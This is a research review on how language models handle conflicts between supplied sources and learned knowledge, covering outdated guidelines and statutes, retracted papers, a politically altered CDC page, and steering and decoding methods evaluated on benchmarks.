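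The formula may be part of the reason. In a collection running from 2000 to 2025, a document that is five years newer gains only 0.1 points, so an older one still outranks it if its similarity score is more than 0.2 higher. In a simpler test with correct dates, a recency rule cut GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none.

Both methods depend on the dates. When dates were missing, the changes ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 points worse, and none of them was clear. When dates were wrong, the formula never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates. Dates can easily be wrong. If a hospital moves its files to a new system in 2026, the program may record 2026 as the date of a 2019 guideline.

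Even when every document is correctly dated, the newest one isn't always the right one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 312 questions about German statutes, many of which depend on an older version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for an apparently drunk driver on March 3, 2017, without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because police couldn't order such tests themselves until August 24 of that year. An assistant that reads the current statute will say the officer acted lawfully. Doctors face the same problem when they judge whether an old prescription was reasonable at the time.

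Web search was markedly biased towards newer law on these historical questions. Two systems that first identified the date of the facts, then searched only the versions in force on that date, did substantially better on every type of question. A Thai benchmark, *NitiBench+* (2026), also found that models improved when they received the law in force at the time instead of the current text. The gain was 0.25 points on its marking scale for amended laws and 0.79 for repealed ones, which a collection of only current law doesn't contain.

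*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks clauses using their period of validity. The main distance is zero if the date in the question falls within that period. Otherwise, it is the time to the nearer end. For a clause in force from January 2020 to December 2023, the distance is zero for a question about June 2022 and about five months for one about June 2024. Combining this distance with similarity improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6% on regulations that a language model had written for the test.

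Measuring how far a source falls outside its valid period has a drawback for law, because a statute that lapsed yesterday counts as almost valid even though it no longer applies. When the dates are exact, it is safer to exclude every source outside its valid period, as Prior and colleagues do. Distance is more useful when the dates are approximate.

### When the model's memory is older

If the input doesn't include a current source, the answer depends on what the model learned. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between successive versions of the same organisation's guideline for their paper *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. GPT-4.1 chose the current recommendation 71.1% of the time and the outdated one 16.9%. GPT-5's figures were 70.7% and 15.1%.

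The models' accuracy declined gradually with the year of the guideline, starting well before their training cutoffs, and did not drop suddenly at the cutoffs. The paper suggests the reason is that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text.

Guan and colleagues found that models recall older guidelines poorly, despite the many articles about them. When asked about a named earlier edition, models were only 25 to 54% as accurate as they were for the current one. Guan and colleagues also asked models to judge an old and a new recommendation for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at about the right year in 3.6% of cases, and its answers formed no coherent pattern in 78%. The sample was small (the percentages fit 55 pairs of guidelines), and a few stray answers may have been enough to make a pattern look incoherent. Even so, a hospital that needs to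 know what a guideline recommended in 2018 should keep the 2018 edition and not rely on the model's memory.

Search tools gave mixed results. One raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it by about 3 points. In one examined failure, the system had found the right guideline but had also fetched web pages that conflicted with it.

Newer models answer more questions correctly without being shown the rule. GPT-6 Astra answered 92.0% of Epstein's Australian questions correctly this way, while Llama 4 Maverick answered 51.5%. Epstein could compare 791 failures with and without the exact clause, and 86% of them disappeared when the model received it. Epstein also traced 153 of the wrong answers given by an early group of ten models. Two-thirds were superseded Australian rules, and 22% were rules from another country. Another 418 wrong answers couldn't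 be traced, so the true share of outdated rules could be quite different.

A model given new guidance may not apply all of it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions. For each, they gave the models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. An assistant might, for instance, lower a dose limit correctly but omit that the new limit applies only to patients over 65. Many omissions were less serious, since 91.6% of Sol's answers were clinically correct.

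For Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, outright replacements were the hardest. It recognised 94.5% of them and fully applied 41.1%. Telling it to put the updated evidence first reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't clearly increase the share that fully applied the revision. The study didn't test leaving the old recommendation out of the input, which would be the simplest way to stop a model from repeating it.

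### Writing new guidance into the weights

Developers can also retrain a model on the new guidance. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They took current recommendations from a set of American cancer guidelines and asked Qwen whether each was correct. When Qwen rejected one, they recorded what it would have recommended instead. Another model then turned these contrasts between the guidelines and Qwen's answers into training questions in four formats.

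The best format was the extended matching question, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers and the model must match each case to the right one, which forces it to tell similar recommendations apart. The researchers tested the model on 1,992 cancer-staging cases and used questions from real clinicians' conversations to check whether its other abilities had been damaged.

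| Update method | Cancer stage correct | Score on clinicians' questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Training on matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Training on the other three formats | 61.5–62.7% | 0.237–0.253 |
| Retrieval (two methods) | 59.6–60.0% | 0.177–0.195 |
| Editing selected weights (two methods) | 57.9–63.8% | 0.087–0.099 |

Training on matching questions brought a very small model close to GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% without any update, but the trained model still got more than a third of the cases wrong. Editing selected weights seriously damaged the model's wider medical ability.

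The weak results for retrieval come from one small model that relied on whatever its search returned, so they shouldn't deter a hospital from using documents. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave stronger models the right page, scores rose by 15 points. Retraining also has to keep up with revisions, and the American guideline for the most common type of lung cancer has four to six new versions a year.

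Huang and colleagues also found that a model can score worse on an outdated test after a good update. They checked two parts of MedGUIDE, the multiple-choice set from the MedDEx tests. On liver cancer, 92.2% of the questions still agreed with the current guideline, and training on matching questions raised the model's score from 63.1% to 82.1%. On lung cancer, only 43.8% still agreed, and the same training lowered the score from 32.7% to 23.2%. A developer who looked only at the lung cancer score might have rejected the better model.

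### What a maintained source needs to record

Large models can use a validity boundary if they receive one, so someone has to write it down. In the invented case of the hospital's drug, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | No more than 20 mg a day |
| Applies to | Patients over 65 |
| In force from | March 1, 2026 |
| In force until | No end date set |
| Replaces | The limit of 30 mg, in force from May 1, 2019 to February 28, 2026 |
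| Last checked | December 1, 2026, against the regulator's label |

The effective dates belong to the recommendation, not the file, because a revision may change only one line of the page. They also have to be separate from the page's publication and upload dates. The last line matters because a blank end date could mean either that the limit still applies or that nobody has checked since March.

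Curators can catch errors that dates alone miss by recording which sources replace which. For each question, Epstein stored the source's address, the day of access, the sentence behind the answer and the date it took effect. A program then fetched the page again and checked that the sentence was still there. The rheumatic fever mistake got through, presumably because the sentence was still in a 2017 review after a newer guideline had replaced its advice. To catch such mistakes, someone has to watch for new guidelines and link the old entries to them. The same kind of link can flag a retracted paper.

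The link also has to identify the exact version. Article 111 of Vietnam's 2012 labour code covered annual leave, but in the 2019 code it covers weekly breaks, and annual leave is in Article 113. An answer from June 2024 about teachers' summer holidays cites Article 111 and quotes the 2012 text, so a program that looked up the number in the current code would find the wrong rule. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* found 2,525 citations whose article number is missing from the latest version of the law or now belongs to different text.

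When rules change, their scope determines who follows the old ones and who follows the new ones. Nam and colleagues give the example of a university where students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules, so both sets of rules are in force at the same time. An emergency rule, such as pass/fail grading during the pandemic, needs an end date as well as a start date, or it will look like the latest permanent policy.

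In law, the effect of a provision can change while its wording stays the same. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that a court or an agency can suspend a provision or alter how it operates, sometimes only for certain parties or places. A program that compares the two versions would find no difference. The paper recommends recording such a ruling as a separate event, with its date and the people it affects, and asking for a legal interpretation when no recognised authority has settled what changed.

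## Sources that are wrong, altered or do not fit the case

A drug list can be up to date and still give the wrong dose. Someone may have typed 20 instead of 30 last week, or the committee may have relied on a trial that a journal later retracted. The organization that publishes the list may have changed it for reasons other than evidence. The listed dose may also be right for most patients but wrong for the one the doctor is asking about. A model can't detect any of these faults from the edition date, so it has to look for other signs.

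### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Individual expert judgments fall somewhere in between. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) reanalysed HealthBench, a test in which clinicians judge models' answers to health questions. For 5,105 answers, two clinicians had each judged whether the answer was factually accurate, and they disagreed on 1,258 (24.6%). If each answer was either accurate or not, one clinician was wrong in each disagreement, so at least 12% of the individual judgments were wrong.

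That minimum leaves out mistakes that both clinicians made. If they erred independently and equally often, a disagreement rate of 24.6% means that each was wrong about 14% of the time and both were wrong about 2% of the time. A hospital that had two people check every entry and settled every disagreement correctly would still keep the 2% of entries that both got wrong. Reviewers who learned from the same textbooks probably share more mistakes than this.

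GPT-4.1 also judged these answers and disagreed with both clinicians on 467 of them. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the data don't show who was right. The counts would fit equally well if the clinicians were about 88% accurate and GPT-4.1 66%, or if GPT-4.1 was always right and the clinicians were about 79% accurate. Someone would have to check the answers against evidence from outside the dataset to choose between these explanations.

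A model can sometimes catch an ordinary mistake from the entry itself. If a drug list gives a usual daily dose of 25 mg and a daily maximum of 20 mg, at least one figure must be wrong. A knowledge graph must also be wrong if it gives a person a death date earlier than their birth date. A program can run checks like these over a whole collection before any doctor uses it and report the failures to its maintainers. But these checks miss errors that are consistent with the rest of the entry, such as a maximum mistyped as 20 mg when the usual dose is 10 mg.

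### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A journal may retract, or withdraw, a paper because of problems found after publication. The text usually keeps circulating in saved copies and in work that cites it, so a model may learn the findings without learning of the retraction.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open models without web access. To give the models a good chance of having read about the retractions, he chose 161 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each model the title and abstract of each article and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

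GPT-OSS-120B identified 29 of the 161 retracted articles, Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 identified 19, so each model described more than 80% of them as not retracted. Their explanations often cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the title or abstract, which suggests that they relied on the supplied text rather than on what they had learned in training. They had learned something about the retractions, because all three identified the same 14 articles, when chance would have produced less than one such overlap. But the details they gave were poor. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, while the journal's notice described problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

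The models rarely made the opposite mistake of saying that an article had been retracted when it had not. Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted. When the models read the full texts, they made 55 false claims of retraction and gave 48,977 correct answers. That is an error rate of about 0.1%, but it excludes another 46,968 replies, around half of the total, that contained no usable answer. When the models read only titles and abstracts, they made 28 false claims and gave 48,803 correct answers.

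Suppose a library holds 100,000 papers, 100 of them retracted. At the rates for titles and abstracts, a model would flag about 15 of the retracted papers and about 57 of the others. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the chance that a paper is retracted from 0.1% to about 20%, which easily justifies looking the paper up. A reader who sees a flag doesn't know whether it is false, so it is hard to act on Thelwall's suggestion that false claims of retraction seem safe to ignore. The answer "not retracted" is of almost no use, because it lowers the chance only from 0.1% to about 0.085%.

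Writing the retraction into the document works much better. Three retracted articles were included in the comparison set by accident, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. When the models read the full texts, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. A hospital's retrieval program could therefore check each paper against a list of retractions and add a notice to the text before the model reads it.

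This helps only once the journal has acted, which can take years. A 2010 study reported that boys who received the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month had three times the odds of an autism diagnosis. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism* (2026), a critic sent his concerns to the journal in June 2024, and the journal retracted the study on May 21, 2026. The journal's reasons included the critically small number of autism cases (31) and a conclusion that overstated the evidence for causation. Neither of the study's two researchers agreed with the retraction. One said they had recognised many of the limitations at the time and had called for larger studies.

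In the meantime, the study had come up at two meetings of the vaccine advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The second was in December 2025, just before the advisers stopped recommending a dose at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. A search for retractions at the time of either meeting would have found nothing. A model that read the study could still have treated a threefold difference based on 31 cases as weak evidence, and checked whether larger studies had found the same.

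### A health agency that contradicts its own record

An institution can also stop following the evidence while its name and web address stay the same. Until November 19, 2025, the CDC said on its autism and vaccines page that studies had shown no link between the two, and that no link had been found with any vaccine ingredient. It then changed the page to say that denying a link is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies have not ruled out infant vaccines as a cause. It added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

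The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it remained only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a doctor whose vote helped Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, become health secretary.

CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* sets out the health department's reasons. The Data Quality Act requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. Official reviews in 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The department concludes that CDC was breaking the law by stating generally that vaccines don't cause autism. It acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association for the measles, mumps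 and rubella vaccine, but objects that the studies reviewed were observational, had serious flaws and could have missed vulnerable groups of children.

The argument's one sound premise is that the reviews found little research on some individual vaccines. But a shortage of studies on a vaccine is not a sign that it causes autism, and no number of studies could rule out every possible link. By the department's standard, an agency could never state that a drug doesn't cause a disease. Alison Singer, who leads the Autism Science Foundation, told reporters that no study can show that one thing does not cause another, and that a large body of research has cleared vaccines.

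The American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and says they clearly show no link between vaccines and autism. The claim linking the measles vaccine to autism goes back to a fraudulent 1998 study that a journal later retracted. The academy and the foundation both condemned the new page.

How the page changed matters as much as its wording. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that the agency had previously revised the page only after consulting experts at two of its centres. CDC officials said that this time political appointees in the health department wrote the change without input from the relevant staff. Kennedy later said he had personally ordered it. The department called it a "common-sense update" in line with its commitment to transparency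 and "gold standard science".

The CDC edited the page again in July 2026 to win Cassidy's support for the nominee to lead the agency. It replaced the footnote about the agreement with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reported that the rest of the page was unchanged, and Cassidy said the page was still wrong. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* found that the page still cited the hepatitis B study two months after its retraction. The page does mention that the government's 2014 review judged the evidence on that vaccine insufficient, but a model that relied on the page would learn that the study had met the review's criteria for reliability and not that it was later retracted. Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet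 Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026) reported that, by August, Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

There seems to be no published test of how models answer when given this page. Even so, the page is a counterexample to the rule "trust the official source". Several refinements of that rule would also fail. The page is newer than the statement it replaced, so preferring recent documents makes matters worse. It is on the agency's real website, so a search restricted to trusted sites would return it.

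If a parent asks an assistant what the CDC's page states, the assistant should report the new wording. If the parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the answer is no, and the assistant should add that the CDC's page now contradicts this and that the evidence doesn't support the change.

To a model trained on older text, a page like this looks much like a regulator's sudden cut in a dose limit, because in both cases an official body contradicts what the model learned. The model can distinguish them by checking for new evidence behind the change. A regulator that lowers a limit normally cites the trial or the reports of harm that led to it, whereas the department relied mainly on old reviews and a stricter standard of proof. Other clues available to the model are that the heading contradicts the text below it, the original footnote described a political agreement, and the main professional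 body for pediatricians rejects the change.

A model's memory is a less independent check than it may seem. Training data that runs past November 2025 probably includes the new wording and the criticism of it. As other documents repeat the page, later training data could contain its claim many times without any new evidence for it.

It is harder to say how far the distrust should spread. In CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, said she would not trust the agency's information on autism. Others quoted in the article thought the messaging change damaged the credibility of federal science generally. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many pediatricians feel unable to send families to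 the CDC for vaccine advice, and that some are writing their own.

A single reliability figure for the CDC would be too crude for a hospital's assistant. The same specialists may still write the agency's page on food poisoning, in which case its track record still applies. Where someone has bypassed those specialists, the hospital needs to estimate π again, because the process that produced the old track record no longer exists.

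### A sound guideline and the wrong patient

A source can be accurate and current and still lead a model to the wrong treatment. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with a published case report of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who had swollen feet, walked unsteadily and often missed her medicines. She was taking diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart, and furosemide, a diuretic that makes the body pass more water. A new scan showed that her heart was pumping less strongly than before.

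They gave the case to OpenEvidence, a service that uses guidelines and medical papers to answer doctors' questions, and compared its plan with what her doctor had done.

| Treatment | OpenEvidence | Her doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem | Consider sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug | Stop it and give losartan |
| Furosemide | Increase the dose | Reduce the dose |
| Metoprolol, taken twice a day | Consider another form, to treat blood pressure | Switch to a once-daily form, so that she has fewer pills to take |
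| Further drugs | Add two | Add none |

Swelling is a common sign of heart failure, and a larger dose of a diuretic is a standard response. But diltiazem can also cause swelling, and her doctor concluded that it had caused hers. The furosemide was treating another drug's side effect, which doctors call a prescribing cascade, and it had worsened her low potassium. The doctor's plan successfully treated both the swelling and the heart condition. OpenEvidence and two medical versions of ChatGPT missed the cascade.

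Kaul and Khurshid argue that guidelines handle such cases badly because experts write them as short decision trees that lead from a diagnosis to a treatment. Finding a cascade means working backwards through the patient's history to ask why each drug was prescribed. Most guidelines also offer no alternative plan for patients who don't take all their pills.

That explanation is plausible, but the example doesn't establish it. The researchers chose a single patient to illustrate their point, and nobody knows how she would have fared under the other plan. They also didn't run the same system without its guidelines, so it might have missed the cascade even without them.

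A second example comes closer to isolating the source's effect. A 28-year-old woman had been hospitalized nine times in a year with an inflamed pancreas. Her doctors found a variant in the cystic fibrosis gene and gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, which resolved the problem. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question. The correct answer was that the drug was effective, with low certainty. They had Google's Gemini check the answers against the drug's official label, using a procedure that other researchers had used to build a test. Gemini approved the wrong answer, that the drug was ineffective.

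When the researchers added the case report to the input, Gemini chose the right answer. To check whether it would recommend ivacaftor to anyone after reading about one success, they invented a patient whose inflammation seemed to come from alcohol. With the same report in its input, Gemini correctly answered that the drug would not help. Gemini could apply the evidence when given it, but this was an easy test because the report described the same patient as the original question.

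The label was correct, and the mistake was to treat a use it omits as one that doesn't work. A drug label lists the uses a regulator has approved and limits how the manufacturer may market the drug. It doesn't cover other uses, which make up 30 to 80% of all prescriptions in some fields. A hospital's list has similar gaps. If it has no entry for children, an assistant shouldn't conclude that children can't take the drug or that the adult limit applies to them.

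In the United States, following a guideline may also protect a doctor against a malpractice claim, though departing from one doesn't in itself show malpractice. Kaul and Khurshid warn that an answer based on guidelines may therefore be easy to defend without being accurate. In large studies, doctors followed guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. Some of those departures are mistakes or reflect outdated training, so the figure doesn't justify a model departing from guidelines as often.

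A model has more evidence of this problem than of a typing error, because the signs are in the patient's notes. Before it recommends treating a new symptom, it can check whether the symptom is a listed side effect of any drug the patient already takes. It can also look for facts that the guideline's conditions don't mention, such as missed doses. Elga would treat the committee as a guru in these cases, so the model should work out what the committee would advise for swelling caused by diltiazem, and not apply its advice for swelling from heart failure.

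### Deliberate changes

Someone may also alter a source on purpose. The experiments with altered drug pages showed that one plausible edit can change a model's answer, so how much to trust a source depends partly on who could have edited it. A hospital can store a digital fingerprint of each document when its pharmacists approve it, and have a program refuse any copy that no longer matches. A provenance record, which lists where a document came from and who changed it, helps staff trace a bad entry. Neither measure shows that the content is true. The CDC's page was authentic and would have passed both checks.

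### Finding fault with everything

Whether a model should overrule a source whenever it finds a fault depends on how often those faults are real. Thelwall asked his three models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, and told them to leave out any they were unsure about. Among the usable answers, DeepSeek R1 reported clear errors in about 80% of the articles, GPT-OSS-120B in 89% and Gemma 3 in 99%.

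Most of these papers can't have had faults that would justify rejecting them. Thelwall looked at some of the faults the models claimed to find in 30 of the articles. Some claims were wrong, and others correctly identified trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point. Only two seemed to be plausible problems of method, and those were too complex for him to be sure. The wording of the question may have encouraged the models to find faults, and stronger models may be more selective.

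Still, a reviewer that objects to almost everything would do serious harm if it could also overrule the source. Suppose a hospital's dosing list has 1,000 entries, 20 of them wrong, and a model reports a "clear error" in 89% of entries. Even if it caught all 20 mistakes, it would also reject about 870 correct entries. If it replaced those with its own figures and was right for 80% of the drugs, it would still replace a correct dose with a wrong one about 174 times.

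People make this mistake too. Kennedy's department also believed that it was correcting the experts when it changed the CDC's page.

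## Shifting the balance while the model answers

A hospital may want its assistant to favour the hospital's drug list over the model's memory, or the reverse if the list has been neglected. Instructions in the prompt have a large but uneven effect, so developers have looked for finer controls that work while the model is answering and leave its weights unchanged. Some of these controls are very effective at making a model favour the source or its memory, but it has been much harder to build one that makes the model favour whichever is correct.

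### Heads that carry the source and heads that carry memory

A language model contains hundreds of small components called attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the word the model is working on. For example, one head might copy a city's name from the first line of the input to the point where the model has to name a capital.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for Poland's capital. For each attention head, they calculated whether its output raised the score of London or of Warsaw. In Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 384 heads, they found one head that consistently favoured the learned capital, and they multiplied its output by −0.7 to reverse its influence. Across nearly 63,000 pairings of a country with a wrong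 city, the model then gave the false capital 88% of the time and the learned one 4% of the time, but making it favour the learned capital was harder.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traced how the two answers reach the end of the input. In the later layers of GPT-2 XL, "memory heads" recall Paris from the word "France", while "context heads" copy Rome from the false sentence. The conflict arises where the two streams merge. On average across eight models, removing heads that favoured the source raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that favoured memory raised the use of the source from 50.3% to 88.8%.

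Jin and colleagues also tried an input with one true sentence and one false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the true sentence instead of recalling it. So when a model keeps its own answer because a supporting passage is present, as GPT-4 often did in Xie and colleagues' experiments, it may be copying that answer from the passage instead of recalling it.

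The division between the two kinds of head later proved less neat. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ranked the heads in Gemma-2b by how much removing each one raised the probability of the source's answer when the source was a single sentence. They then replaced the sentence with a coherent passage arguing for the same answer. For two of the top four heads, removal now lowered that probability. Removing one of these two had raised it by 13 percentage points with the sentence, but lowered it by 17 with the passage.

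Removing more heads could also be less effective. With the coherent passage, the model gave the learned answer a probability of 3%. Removing the best head raised this to 12% and removing the best three to 24%, but removing the best ten raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that a head's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so changing one head changes what later heads do.

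Their own method, JuICE, uses four examples to choose a few heads that have the same effect in every kind of conflict. It then runs the model twice, recording those heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. JuICE beat the earlier methods in most tests, in both directions, but these tests used simple artificial conflicts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) found that interventions on conflicts within a model's memory worked markedly less well with real-world facts than with invented ones.

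### A single direction inside the model

Minder, Du and colleagues (*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, 2024) looked for a single control that decides whether a model answers from the text it is given or from what it has learned. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions paired with a false passage and an instruction either to use only the passage or to ignore it. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the answer called for under both instructions.

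Minder and colleagues took the list of numbers, *h*, that represents the input at one layer and searched for a direction *u*, a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers, that captured the difference between the two instructions and nothing else. They could then replace the part of *h* that lies along *u* with a value *c* of their choice:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u* + *cu*

The first two terms remove the model's existing value along that direction, and the last term adds the new one. At layer 16, setting *c* to 6 made the model answer from the passage, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. With no instruction in the prompt, the model gave both correct answers, one at each setting, for 83% of questions, compared with 95% for the trained model with written instructions. The same direction gave 73% in the chat model before the extra training, so the training did not create this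 control. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

If changing one value at layer 16 can switch the answer, both answers must still be available to the model at that point. Fouilhé and colleagues found something consistent with this when they translated their models' intermediate states into words. In every model family, a decisive gap between the learned answer and the source's answer appeared only in the second half of the network. Pham Van and Tran also cite Jun Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found both answers represented inside a model even when it output only one. An assistant that replies "20 mg" may therefore still represent 30 mg internally, where the doctor can't see it.

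A hospital could use such a control only with a model whose internal states it can change, which rules out most commercial services. Someone also has to choose the value of *c*. Minder and colleagues leave it to future work to automate the model's choice of when to use the source.

### Amplifying the source word by word

Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Weijia Shi and colleagues published in 2024, works on the model's output instead of its internal states. Before a model picks the next word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. CAD runs the model with the source and without it, then combines the two logits for each word:

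new score = (1 + α) × logit with the source − α × logit without it

The method takes each word's logit with the source and adds α times the amount by which the source raised it. If α is zero, the logit stays the same. The larger α is, the more the method favours words that the source made more likely.

Suppose the hospital's list gives 20 mg, the model's own answer is 30 mg, and no other words are possible.

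| | "20" | "30" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the list | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Logit without the list | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| New score when α = 1 | 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 | 2 × 3.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 |

With the list in its input, the model still gives 30 a probability of 62%. The list makes 20 more likely, but not enough to change the answer. CAD amplifies that shift, raising the probability of 20 to 88%. Any α above 0.2 would have changed the answer to 20, and the calculation would be the same if the 20 were a typing error.

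AdaCAD, which Han Wang and colleagues published in 2025, chooses a new α for each word. It sets α equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the source. This divergence runs from 0 when the predictions are identical to about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. In the example it is about 0.09, so the assistant would still answer 30. The rationale is that a source that changes the predictions a lot must supply something the model lacks. But as Proposition 3 showed, a large divergence need not indicate whether the source or the model is right.

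A third method, CK-PLUG, sets its weight using entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. Entropy can differ between the two sides, so that proposition doesn't cover it. Pham Van and Tran didn't test whether entropy indicates which side is right.

### The same question with four sources

They did test how well all three methods work. Their benchmark, GRACE, takes a question and a small piece of the Wikidata knowledge graph that leads to the answer, then changes only the graph. The main tests used 675 questions, each with four versions of the source:

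- the right facts;
- the same facts with one link to the answer missing;
- a wrong answer in place of the right one;
- the right and wrong answers together.

For example, the wrong version named Vladimir Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*, which James Watson wrote, and a model that had simply read the facts repeated Lenin's name.

Pham Van and Tran ran thirteen methods, some on two models and some only on Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer scores zero. The table shows some of the Llama results. The "plain reader" is the model with a prompt that lets it use both the source and its own knowledge. Astute RAG combines the source with passages the model writes from memory, and GenRead uses only passages written from memory.

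| Method | Right source | Missing link | Wrong source | Competing answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.3 | 19.0 | −41.3 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | 11.3 | −8.9 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

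AdaCAD scored highest of any method when the source was correct, but its score was among the worst when the source was wrong. The methods that relied on the model's memory did less badly with wrong sources but lost most of the benefit of correct ones.

The damage is clearest on the 267 questions that Llama could answer without help. Following a wrong source on these questions is over-deference.

| Answer | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD |
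|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% |
| Declined | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| Right | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

When the source was wrong, the plain reader mostly detected a problem and declined to answer. AdaCAD turned most of those refusals into wrong answers, without recovering any more of the answers the model had learned. Its formula probably explains this. A name like Lenin's is very unlikely without the source and much more likely with it, so its score rises more than that of almost anything else the model could write, including a refusal. The learned answer's score falls because the model rated it highly before seeing the source. The same adjustment helps when the source is right. In that case, on the questions Llama could answer unaided, AdaCAD was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader.

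When the source was wrong, AdaCAD's α averaged 0.345 at the first word if the model's own answer was right and 0.343 if it was wrong, so α didn't distinguish the two cases. It was slightly higher with wrong sources than with right ones (0.335 against 0.284), which means the method gave the source slightly more weight when the source was wrong. AdaCAD's score also fell from −38.2 in the third of cases with the lowest α to −79.1 in the third with the highest, although this trend disappeared when the researchers averaged α over every word of the answer.

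Amplification probably doesn't account for the whole difference between 19.9% and 69.7%. The plain reader's prompt included an instruction not to follow either source blindly and a set word for declining, while CAD and AdaCAD used the prompt from AdaCAD's code. CAD also made fewer mistakes than AdaCAD despite using an α of 1, well above anything AdaCAD can reach. Running AdaCAD's prompt with α set to zero would show how much of the difference comes from the formula.

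### Writing down what the model knows

These methods lack evidence about the model's side and an estimate of how often the source is right, so Pham Van and Tran built a four-step system to supply both.

1. The model lists up to eight short facts it believes about the question, and marks whether each one confirms, contradicts or adds to the source. It does this six times. In one example, it named Tinbergen as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser all six times, which is right. A false claim about Tinbergen's own adviser came up once.
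2. A small trained program estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful, and turns this into a confidence. The model then sees the note with a matching phrase: "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the unedited source and the notes, and writes an answer that keeps both sides. Asked which award John Steinbeck received, it reported that the source gave the Alabama Hall of Fame, and added that as far as it knew he had won the Nobel Prize in Literature.
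4. If the user needs a single answer, a second program called the selector estimates the probability that each candidate is right. It adjusts the source's candidates for how reliable the source is, then gives the most probable candidate if it exceeds one half and otherwise declines.

The confidence in the second step reflects both how likely a note is to be true and how useful it is. The system multiplies the odds that a note is true by 2 if the note is useful and by 0.25 if it is peripheral. A useful note with a 50% chance of being true therefore gets a confidence of 67%, and a peripheral one gets 20%. This keeps uncertain but relevant facts under consideration and gives trivia less weight.

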